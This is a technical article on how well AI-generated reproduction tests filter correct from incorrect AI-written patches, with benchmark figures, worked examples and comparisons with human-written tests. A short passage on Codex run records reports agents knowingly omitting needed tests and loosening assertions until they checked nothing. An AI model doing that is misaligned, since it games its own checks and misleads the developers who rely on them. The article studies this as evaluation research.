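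It is also unclear exactly which rule the filter applied. As stated, the rule keeps a patch whose tests all passed on the old code and still pass afterwards, even though no test reproduced the bug. Elsewhere in the paper, Mündler and colleagues write that they kept only patches that made a previously failing test pass. In conference slides, they describe the filter as checking the benchmark's success criterion on the agent's own tests, and that criterion also requires at least one test to fail first.

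The difference could matter, because SWE-agent wrote at least one test that passed both before and after the reference patch for 27 issues (9.8%), which is more than the total number of patches the filter seems to have kept. The recall weakly suggests that the filter used the looser rule. SWE-agent had a successful test for only 7 of the 50 issues it fixed, and those alone would give a recall of 14%. The filter must have kept the other three or four correct patches for another reason. Their tests may have passed even before the patch was applied, or may have passed on the agent's patch but failed on the reference patch.

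### Otter++ on 22 repair systems

Ahmed and colleagues ran five Otter++ tests per issue on patches from the top 22 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, covering 449 issues and 49,390 test runs. They used the any-pass rule, which discards a patch only if all five tests fail on it. Precision after filtering was between 65% and 92%, and recall was between 30% and 41% for all but one system.

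Recall was only 44% because more than half of the issues had no valid test. The low recall also suggests that a pass counted only if the test had first failed on the old code. Without that requirement, the filter would have kept almost every patch for any issue with an irrelevant test, and recall would probably have been higher.

For the system then ranked third, precision rose from 60.8% to 91.9% at a recall of 33%. The false acceptance rate works out at about 4.5% and the likelihood ratio at about 7. Applied to 449 patches, these rates give the following approximate counts:

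| | Correct patches | Incorrect patches |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 90 | 8 |
| Discarded | 183 | 168 |

Anyone who merges only the patches the filter keeps would merge 98, of which 8 are wrong. But 52% of the patches the filter discards are correct, compared with 61% of all patches. The odds that a discarded patch is correct are the original odds multiplied by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), a factor of 0.70 here.

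The false acceptance rate of 4.5% is surprisingly low for the any-pass rule, which should raise it. The rate is low partly because the tests were often bad. A test with a broken import, for example, fails on every patch, so it never accepts an incorrect one. Suppose that all five tests reject every patch for 56% of issues, and that the agent's patches are correct equally often on the other 44%. On that 44%, recall would be 75% and the false acceptance rate about 10%. Tests that reject everything lower *a* and *b* in the same proportion, so they reduce recall without changing the likelihood ratio or precision.

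If that were the whole story, a better test generator would raise recall at no cost in precision.

### e-Otter++ on five stronger systems

e-Otter++ is a better test generator. Ahmed and colleagues ran its tests on patches from five newer leaderboard systems, once with tests written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and once with tests written by GPT-4o. The last two columns are calculated.

| System | Test writer | Base rate | Precision after filtering | Recall | False acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio |
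|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tools_claude-4-opus | Claude | 74.2% | 78.8% | 72.6% | 56% | 1.3 |
| tools_claude-4-opus | GPT-4o | 74.2% | 81.5% | 57.7% | 38% | 1.5 |
| tools_claude-4-sonnet | Claude | 73.5% | 78.1% | 73.3% | 57% | 1.3 |
| tools_claude-4-sonnet | GPT-4o | 73.5% | 79.6% | 59.0% | 42% | 1.4 |
| sweagent_claude-4-sonnet | Claude | 68.4% | 74.5% | 69.9% | 52% | 1.3 |
| sweagent_claude-4-sonnet | GPT-4o | 68.4% | 74.8% | 56.6% | 41% | 1.4 |
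| aime_coder | Claude | 67.9% | 78.4% | 58.8% | 34% | 1.7 |
| aime_coder | GPT-4o | 67.9% | 82.3% | 47.9% | 22% | 2.2 |
| openhands | Claude | 66.1% | 73.4% | 72.8% | 51% | 1.4 |
| openhands | GPT-4o | 66.1% | 75.4% | 58.8% | 37% | 1.6 |

Recall is about twice as high as with Otter++, but the likelihood ratio is much lower. With Claude's tests, the filter lets through more than half of the top system's incorrect patches. On 449 issues, it would discard about 91 correct patches to remove about 51 incorrect ones.

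Ahmed and colleagues don't give the acceptance rule for this experiment. They describe the Otter++ rule just before it, then cite the share of issues for which at least one of ten tests was valid, 71.7%, as the reason to expect better recall. The results fit a rule that accepts a patch if it passes any of the ten tests. With Claude's tests, four of the five recalls lie between 69.9% and 73.3%, close to that 71.7%, while the single test that e-Otter++ selects was valid for only 63.0% of issues. With GPT-4o's tests, four recalls lie between 56.6% and 59.0%, again close to the any-of-ten figure of 57.9%, while the selected test was valid for 51.4%. The exception is aime_coder, whose recall is about 10 to 14 points below the others with either model's tests. This suggests that the cause is its patches, or how they ran, rather than the tests.

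The larger number of tests explains little of the rise in false acceptance from 4.5% to over 50%. Ten tests are two groups of five, so if each group on its own passes 4.5% of the incorrect patches, the ten together can pass at most 9%. Tests being valid more often doesn't explain the rise either, because by the argument above that would have raised recall and false acceptance in proportion, and recall only roughly doubled while false acceptance rose about twelvefold.

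The remaining possible explanations are the tests' strictness and the patches themselves. The repair loop in e-Otter++ rewrites tests until they fail in the way the issue describes, which may produce more tests that check only the reported example. Stronger agents may also make subtler mistakes. Their wrong patches are more likely to resemble patch C, which fixes the reported example but misses a related case. Weaker agents' wrong patches often leave the example itself broken, which almost any working test catches. Some patches counted as incorrect may also be correct ones that the hidden tests wrongly reject, and these make up a larger share of the failures as agents improve. Both the tests and the systems changed between the two experiments, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

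The comparison between the two test writers is cleaner because the patches are the same. GPT-4o writes valid tests less often, but its tests gave higher precision for all five systems. In this experiment, the stronger test writer gave higher recall but slightly lower precision.

### Why "doubled" and "up five points" don't compare

The SWT-Bench filter more than doubled precision, and the e-Otter++ filter raised it by about five points. Each gain depends on the starting precision as well as the filter. No filter can double a precision that starts above 50%, and a system at 74.2% can gain at most 25.8 points.

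The odds formula allows a fairer comparison, in which each filter starts from each of the three base rates. The published results are on the diagonal and the others are hypothetical:

| Filter | Starting from 18% | Starting from 61% | Starting from 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench, likelihood ratio 4.1 | 48% | 87% | 92% |
| Otter++, third-ranked system, 7.3 | 62% | 92% | 95% |
| e-Otter++ with Claude, top system, 1.3 | 22% | 67% | 79% |

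The SWT-Bench filter would have gained 18 points from a starting precision of 74%, and the e-Otter++ filter would have gained four from 18%. The SWT-Bench filter does perform better, but comparing "doubled" with "five points" is a poor measure of the gap. Otter++ raised the odds of a correct patch more than any other filter in the table, yet its precision rose by only half, from 60.8% to 91.9%. Across all 22 systems, the relative gains from Otter++ ranged from 22% to 167%. The system with the largest gain must have had a base rate below about 35%, since 2.67 times anything higher would exceed the top precision of 92%.

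The hypothetical figures assume that a filter has the same likelihood ratio on another agent's patches. If stronger agents make subtler mistakes, the 92% and 95% in the last column are too high.

The number of correct patches a filter discards depends on the base rate as well as on recall. The SWT-Bench filter had by far the lowest recall, but SWE-agent produced few correct patches to lose. By the calculated rates, the filter discarded about 40 correct patches and about 215 incorrect ones, or 0.2 correct patches for every incorrect one. The ratio was 1.1 for Otter++ and 1.8 for e-Otter++, although e-Otter++ had the highest recall of the three. As agents improve, a larger share of the patches that fail a generated test will be correct, unless the tests improve as well.

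### Filtering results from 2026

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on 120 bugs that people at Google had reported. The repair agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, was told to write a fix and a test in either order. It made 20 attempts per bug, producing 2,400 patches, and 18% of them passed the developers' test. Keeping only the patches for which the agent's test failed before the fix and passed after it gave a precision of 44% and a recall of 41%. These figures imply a false acceptance rate of 11% and a likelihood ratio of 3.6.

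The base rate happens to be the same as SWE-agent's on SWT-Bench, so here the precisions are directly comparable. They are close, at 44% and 47.8%, but Google's filter kept twice the share of correct patches. The bugs and programming languages differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate progress between the two models.

Much of the lost recall came from missing tests rather than wrong ones. Only 58% of the correct patches contained any test, and the filter discarded the rest. Of those with a test, about 71% passed the check. Cheng and colleagues inspected failed runs and found that agents had often written a test and then deleted it before finishing, as if it were a temporary file. A clearer instruction to leave the test in place might recover some of the correct patches that had none.

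Cheng and colleagues also added a language model that read the bug report, the patch and the test log, and judged whether the test had failed because of the reported bug. This raised precision by one point, to 45%, and left recall at 41%. When they instead kept only the patches whose test was valid, precision was 77% and recall was 36%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 15. Checking whether a test is valid requires the correct fix.

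The gap between 3.6 and 15 shows that invalid tests reduced precision here, unlike in the simplified account of Otter++ above. An agent that writes a patch and a test in the same run can adjust each until they agree, so an invalid test may well pass an incorrect patch. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measured the same dependence with GPT-5-mini and found that the fix and the test were both wrong 1.87 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

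With 20 patches per bug, only one correct patch has to survive the filter for the bug to be fixed. Losing 59% of the correct patches therefore does not mean losing 59% of the bugs that the agent can fix.

The best evidence for newer models is the benchmark that Lu and colleagues published in October 2026. They used an all-pass rule, accepting a patch only if it passed every test in a model's set. As in the Caddy case, their figures give recall directly but only an upper limit on false acceptance, because runs without a usable result count as neither accepted nor rejected. The table shows six of their 12 combinations of model and agent software, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The last two columns are calculated.

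| Test writer | Recall | False acceptance rate, at most | Likelihood ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50% | 11% | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 16% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 14% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 62% | 15% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 26% | 3.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | 20% | 2.1 |

Claude Opus 5's tests have about the same recall as e-Otter++ and roughly the same likelihood ratio as the SWT-Bench filter. About 34% of the benchmark's patches are correct, and filtering with these tests would raise precision to about 71%. If 74% of the patches were correct before filtering, precision would rise to about 93%.

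These estimates are rough. The acceptance figures include tests whether or not they first fail on the old code. Lu and colleagues also average over tasks with equal weight, so pooling all the patches could give different results. They also removed tasks on which test generators consistently succeeded, which probably makes recall lower than on ordinary issues.

The best choice of test writer depends on the base rate. GPT-5.6-sol's tests are stricter than Claude Opus 4.8's and discard far more correct patches. When the base rate is 34%, the stricter tests give a precision of about 69%, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.8's. When it is 74%, the figures are about 93% and 90%. At this higher base rate, the stricter tests add three points of precision but lose 26 points of recall, which is hard to justify unless incorrect patches do serious harm.

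Both rates also vary a lot between kinds of task. On issues from SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted 79% of correct patches and rejected 83% of incorrect ones. On DeepSWE, a set of longer engineering tasks, they accepted 34% of correct patches and rejected 97% of incorrect ones. Someone who measured the filter on the first set and used it on the second would expect to lose 21% of the correct patches but would actually lose 66%.

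Within a benchmark, the errors cluster by issue. GPT-5.6-sol's tests have an average recall of 50%, but for 29% of tasks they accepted every correct patch in a pool that averages about 45. That would almost never happen if each correct patch independently had a 50% chance of passing. When the test itself is wrong, generating more patches for the same issue therefore does little to recover lost recall, but generating a new test might help.

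Changing the acceptance rule raises or lowers recall and false acceptance together, but training the model that writes the tests can improve both. Lu and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-30B on examples of agents writing tests. They selected the examples either by whether the tests were fail-to-pass on the reference patch or by how well the tests judged many correct and incorrect patches. With the same amount of added training data, the second method led to tests that accepted 50% of correct patches, compared with 44% for the first, and rejected 64% of incorrect ones, compared with 59%. Doubling the data selected by the second method raised its figures to 52% and 72%.

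## Why do generated tests accept wrong patches and reject correct ones?

Each assertion in a test combines an input with a requirement on the result. A test accepts a wrong patch if it lacks the input that would expose the mistake, or if its requirement is too loose to catch it. It rejects a correct patch if it requires something that the issue does not, or if the test's own code is broken. All of these faults are easy to produce for `parse_size`, the function that should turn "1.5 KB" into 1536:

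| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The test tries only "1.5 KB" | Accepts patch C, which fixes kilobytes but not megabytes |
| Weak assertion | The test requires only a result above 1,000 | Accepts patch B, which returns 1024 |
| Unstated requirement | The test requires Python's own error wording | Rejects patch D, which has a clearer message |
| Wrong expected result | The test requires 1500 | Rejects patch A |
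| Broken test code | The test calls the function incorrectly | Rejects every patch |

Broken test code can be hard to spot:

```python
class TestSize:
    parse = parse_size

    def test_fraction(self):
        assert self.parse("1.5 KB") == 1536
```

Python treats a function stored on a class as a method, so `self.parse("1.5 KB")` also passes the test object as the first argument. `parse_size` takes only one argument, so the call raises an error on the old code and on every patch.

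Some of these faults are easy to fix. Replacing "above 1,000" with "equal to 1536" catches patch B without adding any risk of rejecting a correct patch, because the issue gives the number. When the issue doesn't specify a behaviour, the test writer has to choose between leaving it unchecked, which risks accepting a wrong patch, and guessing what the developers want, which risks rejecting a correct one.

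### What the Caddy issue left out

GPT-5.6-sol faced this choice twice in its test for Caddy's `default_bind` setting, described earlier. In outline, the two checks were:

```text
default_bind with several addresses:
    the parsed addresses must match, in any order
default_bind with no address:
    parsing must report an error
```

The issue doesn't specify the order or how to handle the empty setting. The model's test didn't check the order, so it accepted an incorrect patch. It also required a guessed behavior for the empty setting, which led it to reject a correct patch.

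The issue never mentions the order, so ignoring it is a reasonable reading. The patch that the test accepted counts as incorrect only because it fails the hidden tests, which do check the order. Hidden tests also accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), new tests rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) identifies hidden tests that some reasonable fixes would fail.

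### Running the tests on 82,579 patches

The Caddy patches belong to SWEPatchTest, a benchmark Lu and colleagues built to measure both kinds of error. They started with 1,144 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. A language model read each task's issue, reference patch and hidden tests, then scored the hidden tests from 0 to 100, with points deducted for weak assertions and for checks tied to one implementation. Lu and colleagues kept the 849 tasks that scored at least 80 and reviewed the results by hand. The Caddy task passed this audit, although its hidden tests check for an order that the issue doesn't specify.

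They then tried a panel of test generators on each task and removed the tasks whose bug the panel consistently reproduced. This left 619 tasks in ten programming languages.

The patches came from 23 models, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-6 Astra. For each task, Lu and colleagues sorted the patches into a correct pool, for those that passed all the hidden tests, and an incorrect pool for the rest. They removed patches whose changed lines closely resembled another's in the same pool, then capped each pool at 128, choosing patches that differed as much as possible. Across all tasks, the final pools contain 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra supplied patches but wrote none of the generated tests, so the best current models would probably score higher.

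The variety in the pools matters because correct patches can differ widely. In one Redis issue, a number from a Lua script reached a database command in a format the command could not read. One correct patch changes how the script interface formats numbers, and another changes a condition in a number-conversion library. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both, but a test that requires a call to a particular helper function might reject a correct patch.

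If most agents fix a bug the way the developers did, a filter will receive that fix many times in practice, but the pool will contain it at most once after near-duplicates are removed. Unusual patches therefore count for more in the benchmark than in practice, which may make the tests look worse at accepting correct patches.

Lu and colleagues extend SWT-Bench's notation to a whole test suite *T*. The result exec(*T*, *R*) is P if every test passes, F if at least one fails consistently, and ⊥ if the run gives no usable answer, for example because it timed out. For task *i*, with old code *Rᵢ* and reference patch *refᵢ*, three quantities describe the suite *Tᵢ*:

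- *gᵢ* is 1 if the suite reproduces the issue, meaning exec(*Tᵢ*, *Rᵢ*) = F and exec(*Tᵢ*, *Rᵢ*∘*refᵢ*) = P. Otherwise it is 0.
- *cᵢ* is the share of correct patches *p* for which exec(*Tᵢ*, *Rᵢ*∘*p*) = P.
- *wᵢ* is the share of incorrect patches *p* for which exec(*Tᵢ*, *Rᵢ*∘*p*) = F.

The reproduction, acceptance and rejection rates are the averages of *gᵢ*, *cᵢ* and *wᵢ* over the 619 tasks. The average of *cᵢ* is the recall from the previous section. The *joint validation rate* is the share of tasks where *gᵢ* = *cᵢ* = *wᵢ* = 1, meaning that the suite reproduces the issue, accepts every correct patch and rejects every wrong one.

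The best combination mentioned earlier used GPT-5.6-sol. It reproduced the issue on 59.29% of tasks, but its joint validation rate was only 9.21% (95% confidence interval about 7% to 11.5%). Its lead on that rate over Claude Fable 5.1 (7.92%) and Claude Opus 5 (7.11%) could be due to chance. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones.

Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced, at 74.12% and 76.47%, with a joint validation rate of 5.49%. On a task with the average number of patches, GPT-5.6-sol's tests would reject about 22 of 45 correct patches and accept about 10 of 89 incorrect ones. Opus 4.8's tests would reject about 11 of the correct patches and accept about 23 of the incorrect ones. Each model's tests would therefore misclassify about 33 of the 133 patches, but most of GPT-5.6-sol's errors would be rejections of correct patches, while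 most of Opus 4.8's would be acceptances of incorrect ones.

Wrong rejections are also more concentrated in particular tasks than wrong acceptances are. As the previous section showed, GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted every correct patch on 29% of tasks, but on the rest they accepted only about 30% of correct patches on average. They rejected every incorrect patch on 47.66% of tasks, and on the rest they still rejected about 78% of incorrect patches. This may be because a wrong expected result or a broken call makes nearly every correct patch fail, while a missing input lets through only the patches that contain one particular mistake.

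A high rejection rate can be a sign of bad tests. Kimi K3's tests rejected every incorrect patch on 49.43% of tasks, more often than GPT-5.6-sol's tests did. But they reproduced the issue on only 33.12% of tasks and accepted only 40.64% of correct patches.

### A closer look at 286 failed tests

*TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents another benchmark, for which experts sorted failed tests by cause. The benchmark has 300 tasks from 17 earlier benchmarks. About 60% come from collections of real repository issues, and the rest include programming-contest problems and performance work. Each task has ten implementations: a reference solution, four other correct ones and five incorrect ones.

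Two experts first looked for hidden tests that might reject correct solutions or miss wrong ones, and Li and colleagues dropped any task that still raised doubts. Agents then had 30 attempts per task to produce the other nine implementations, and Li and colleagues used the hidden tests to label each attempt. The correct implementations also had to differ enough from one another in structure. This procedure excludes tasks that agents nearly always solve or nearly always fail.

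A generated test succeeds if it fails on the starting code, accepts all five correct implementations and rejects all five incorrect ones. Li and colleagues evaluated 14 combinations of model and agent, including these:

| Test writer | Succeeds on the reference alone | Accepts other correct solutions | Rejects incorrect solutions | Succeeds on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 59.67% | 72.67% | 79.33% | 28.00% |
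| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum reasoning | 54.00% | 61.33% | 86.00% | 23.33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, low reasoning | 35.33% | 50.33% | 81.67% | 14.67% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 48.67% | 81.00% | 48.67% | 19.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.00% | 77.67% | 74.33% | 19.00% |
| GLM 5.2 | 39.33% | 44.33% | 90.33% | 10.00% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score. Its tests succeeded on the reference patch for 179 tasks, but on all ten implementations for only 84. The other 95 would count as successes in a benchmark that uses only the reference patch. GPT-5.6-sol again wrote strict tests, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, as on SWEPatchTest. When it reasoned for longer, its tests accepted more correct solutions and rejected more incorrect ones, so a model can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

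To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues sampled 50 failures from the best combination in each of six model families. They set aside 14 that had timed out. Two experts independently sorted the other 286 into seven types, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. The types form three groups:

- **Coverage gaps (99 tests, 34.6%).** The test leaves out an input or an entire requirement. One test for comparing poker hands never set a straight that begins with an ace against three of a kind. It accepted a program that mistook such a straight for a hand with nothing but a high card.
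- **Faulty checks (143 tests, 50.0%).** The test exercises the right behaviour but judges it badly. The check may be too weak, apply the wrong standard or depend on an incidental detail of one implementation. One test for a bracket parser included unmatched brackets but checked only the number of results, so it accepted a program that threw away valid groups.
- **Execution errors (44 tests, 15.4%).** The test's own code fails. The `self.parse` mistake in the example above is modelled on one of these.

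Coverage gaps let wrong patches through, and execution errors mostly reject correct ones. Faulty checks can do either, so the three shares don't show which error is more common. The shares also count failed tests rather than misjudged patches, so a test whose broken call rejects all five correct implementations would count the same as one whose missing input lets through a single incorrect implementation.

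Because a large share of the checks are faulty, running more of the code only partly solves the problem. Across the 14 combinations, tests that executed more of the changed code did better overall. But Claude Fable 5.1's tests executed 82% of the changed code on average and still misjudged at least one implementation on most tasks.

### Why all-or-nothing scores are low

On both benchmarks, a test counts toward the main score only if it classifies every patch correctly, which gets harder as the number of patches grows. If a test has a 99% chance of classifying each patch correctly, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of classifying all ten patches correctly in a pool of ten, but only a 26% chance of doing so for all 133 in a pool of the average SWEPatchTest size. The 28.00% on one benchmark and the 9.21% on the other therefore can't be compared directly.

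Li and colleagues measured the effect on 50 of their tasks. They collected more implementations, so that each task had the reference, seven other correct solutions and seven incorrect ones. Six models had each written one test suite per task, and these 300 suites stayed the same as the pool grew. If a suite accepts *s* of the seven other correct solutions, the chance that it accepts *a* of them picked at random is

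C(*s*, *a*) / C(7, *a*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A suite that wrongly rejects one of the seven has an 86% chance of getting past one added solution, a 29% chance of getting past five, and no chance of getting past all seven.

Of the 300 suites, 148 (49.33%) succeeded on the reference solution alone. Of these 148, 112 also accepted all seven other correct solutions, 88 rejected all seven incorrect ones, and 70 (23.33% of the 300) did both. Adding five incorrect solutions reduced the score from 49.33% to 30.49%, and adding the last two reduced it only to 29.33%. A suite that gives a wrong result for one solution to an issue tends to do so for several, so a small pool of solutions is enough to expose most of the faulty suites.

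Of the 148 suites that succeeded on the reference, 60 accepted at least one incorrect solution and 36 rejected a correct one. A valid test is thus more likely to be too lax than too strict. GPT-5.6-sol's low acceptance rate on SWEPatchTest is consistent with this, because that average also includes the 41% of tasks where its tests failed to reproduce the issue, and such tests usually reject correct patches.

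An all-or-nothing score understates how useful a filter is on average. A suite that misjudges one of 133 patches scores zero, the same as a suite that misjudges all of them. In practice, a filter judges only the patches an agent proposes for an issue, often just one. GPT-5.6-sol's tests judged every patch correctly on only 9% of tasks, yet a correct patch was at least four times as likely to pass them as an incorrect one. The all-or-nothing score is more relevant when an agent makes many attempts at the same issue, because a single gap in the tests can then be enough to let a wrong patch through.

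Selecting hard tasks further lowers the scores on SWEPatchTest. The audit left 849 tasks and the final benchmark has 619, so Lu and colleagues removed up to 230 because their bugs were easy to reproduce. If GPT-5.6-sol had reproduced the bugs in all 230, its reproduction rate over the 849 tasks would be 70% instead of 59%. If its tests had also accepted every correct patch for those 230 tasks, its acceptance rate would be 64% instead of 50%.

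The joint validation rate is harder to adjust. GPT-5.6-sol judged every patch correctly on 57 (16%) of the 367 tasks it reproduced. If the same share applied to the removed tasks, the rate would rise only to about 11%. Patches for the removed tasks were probably easier to judge too, but even perfect results on all of them would raise the rate to only 34%.

The selection also raised DeepSWE's share of the benchmark from 10% to 18%, because no DeepSWE task that passed the audit was dropped as too easy. GPT-5.6-sol's joint validation rate was 2.73% on DeepSWE and 16.17% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

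### Are tests written by people any better?

Tests written by people have the same faults. When Lu and colleagues audited the hidden tests of SWE-bench Pro, which come from real projects, 270 of the 731 tasks scored too low to keep.

The most detailed comparison of individual tests found little difference between those written by AI and by humans. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) compared tests from Django and Pandas, two large Python projects with mostly human-written tests, with those from a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks, usually without being told when to add tests. In one experiment, Leith undid the code change made alongside each test and checked whether the test then failed. In another, Leith made small changes to that code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and counted how many each test detected.

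| Tests | Fail when the original change is undone | Deliberate changes detected | Tests with a critical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's tool | 96.6% | 53.2% | 2.0% |
| Django | 97.7% | 48.0% | 1.5% |
| Pandas | 95.4% | 45.0% | 0.3% |

The last column comes from a review in which AI agents graded the design of each test and a person confirmed the critical flaws. Leith concludes that Claude's tests are no weaker than the human ones. The first experiment is easier than it looks, because undoing a change that added a new function makes any test of that function fail. In the second, harder experiment, both human and AI tests missed about half of the changes.

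In all three projects, when a test still passed after a change was undone, the usual reason was that its assertion held for both the old behaviour and the new. The design review found a similar fault in one of Claude's tests, for a function that looks up a file by its exact path and, if that fails, by part of its name. The test was meant to check that the exact match takes priority, but it set up only one file, which both methods find, so it still passed when Leith removed the exact match.

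Newer models write better tests. In Quay, a container registry maintained by Red Hat, 10.3% of the sampled tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% of those by later Claude models. Leith's study covers only Python code and Claude models, and Leith's group developed the main AI-written project.

Undoing a fix or inserting a mistake shows whether a test catches wrong code, but not whether it would accept a different correct solution, which also matters for a filter. The design review did look for tests tied to incidental details of the implementation, and found no serious cases in Claude's tool. However, Claude wrote those tests alongside the code and could run them on it, whereas a model writing a reproduction test has to specify the right result before the correct code exists.

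AI-written tests compare better with human-written ones when researchers judge whole suites instead of single tests, partly because agents write so many tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. On average, the agents' suites detected more deliberate changes to the code than the originals did, though on large projects Codex's suites did only about as well as the originals. Claude Code wrote roughly seven times as many tests as the human developers, but each covered an average of 2.2 lines of code, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test. A filter usually relies on one or a few tests per issue, so it gains little from a large suite.

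Pasternak and colleagues also read the records of 675 Codex runs. In 15.3% of them, the agent skipped relevant code or knowingly left out something it should have tested. In 11.1%, the final tests had poor expected results. Some of these tests required behaviour that the agent had recognised as wrong, and others had an assertion that the agent had loosened until it no longer checked what it was meant to. Tests like these would let wrong patches through a filter.

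Two other studies used AIDev, a collection of code changes by agents that predates the newest models in Leith's study. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that AI-written tests were longer than human ones and contained more assertions, but had simpler logic and increased code coverage by similar amounts. When tests are used as a filter, each extra assertion could catch a wrong patch or reject a correct one.

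The second study is less favourable to AI. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) counted patterns in Python test files that risk making tests *flaky*, so that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Examples include using random numbers, file access and the current time. Files from agents had 0.41 such patterns on average, compared with 0.30 for files from people. Agents' files also tried nearly twice as many kinds of edge case, such as zero or an empty list.

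These counts are weak evidence of flakiness, because a test that opens a file can still be stable. Jhanglani and colleagues describe a plan to run a sample of tests 100 times each, but they report only the pattern counts. Their program also recognised assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agent files. The agents' files may therefore contain more risky patterns only because more of them contain substantial tests.

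Flaky tests can make a filter accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. A test that fails at random half the time has a 25% chance of failing on the old code and then passing on the patched code, even if the patch does nothing. A good test that fails at random 10% of the time rejects 10% of the correct patches it would otherwise accept. Running each test several times exposes most of these cases. Lu and colleagues reran tests that gave inconsistent results, and gave a test no credit if its results remained unstable.

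### Training on tests that tell patches apart

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, the small model from the previous section, on tests selected either by reproduction or by how well they worked for judging pools of patches. All versions learned from examples of agents repairing code, and all but one also from examples of DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing tests. No project appeared in both the training data and the benchmarks.

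| Training data | Reproduces the issue | Rejects incorrect patches | Accepts correct patches | Joint validation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair examples only | 8.89% | 20.75% | 25.28% | 1.29% |
| Plus tests selected by reproduction | 39.26% | 59.00% | 43.98% | 2.26% |
| Plus tests selected by patch judgments | 40.39% | 64.37% | 50.27% | 3.23% |
| Same selection, twice as many test examples | 41.20% | 72.14% | 51.62% | 3.88% |
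| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for comparison | 29.89% | 80.53% | 44.62% | 3.88% |

Most of the improvement came from having any test-writing examples. Selecting them by patch judgments raised reproduction by only one percentage point, so a benchmark that measured only reproduction would have missed most of the gain in acceptance and rejection. The joint validation rates are equivalent to 14 and 20 of 619 tasks, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

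With twice as many test examples, the small model reproduced more issues than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose output it was trained on. Its tests also accepted more correct patches than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's tests did, but rejected fewer incorrect ones.

The same training also made the model better at repairing code. With the largest set of test examples, the average share of issues it resolved rose from 67.5% to 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, from 55.1% to 63.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 46.6% to 50.7% on SWE-bench Pro. It also needed fewer steps, 81 instead of 107 on SWE-bench Verified. Some of this improvement may come from the amount of data, since the version without test examples was trained on less data. With equal amounts of data, selecting tests by patch judgments instead of reproduction added less than one percentage point on each benchmark.

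## What if the same model writes the patch and the test?

When a patch passes a generated test, the patch and the test agree about what the program should do. This is good evidence that the patch is correct if the test would probably have exposed a mistake in it. The evidence is weaker if both are based on the same misreading of the issue.

Suppose the `parse_size` issue also requires fractional results to be rounded up, so that "1.3 KB", which is 1331.2 bytes, becomes 1332. A model that misses this requirement writes a patch that rounds down. It may miss the requirement again when it writes the test, and assert 1331. The test fails on the old code and passes on the patch, so the filter keeps an incorrect patch. Regression tests don't catch the error, because the old code never accepted fractions.

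Suppose a model writes one patch for each of 100 issues and misreads 20 of them, so those patches are wrong. Of the other 80 patches, 40 are correct and 40 contain ordinary coding mistakes. The model also misreads 20 of the 100 issues when it writes the tests. A test based on the right reading passes 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones, while a test based on a misreading passes only patches with the same misreading.

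| How often the misreadings coincide | Misread patches with a matching test | Recall | False acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As often as chance predicts | 4 of 20 | 72% | 15% | 4.9 | 77% |
| 1.87 times as often as chance | 7.5 of 20 | 76% | 20% | 3.8 | 71% |
| Always | 20 of 20 | 90% | 40% | 2.3 | 60% |

In every row, the tests for 20 issues are based on a misreading, so a benchmark that ran the tests on the reference patch would score every row the same. Yet the tests become steadily worse filters from one row to the next. Recall rises even so, because fewer of the misreadings fall on issues where the patch is correct, and anyone who looked only at recall would think the filter had improved. The middle row uses the ratio that *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measured for GPT-5-mini, although that ratio covers wrong fixes and tests of every kind.

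### Fixing an issue and testing it

The SWT-Bench results from Mündler and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. SWE-agent both fixed and successfully tested only 7 of the 276 issues, about as many as chance predicts. Their simpler single-prompt method fixed 16 issues and successfully tested 26, but only one issue was in both groups. For either method, they found no statistical evidence of a link between fixing an issue and successfully testing it.

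If successes are independent, failures are too. SWE-agent failed at both tasks on 189 issues, and chance predicts 190. Some of these double failures would get past the filter, such as a patch and a test that both round the wrong way. Others wouldn't, such as a patch that breaks an unrelated function and a test with a syntax error. For about half of the issues, SWE-agent wrote no test that failed on the old code, so those tests couldn't meet the fail-to-pass condition for any patch.

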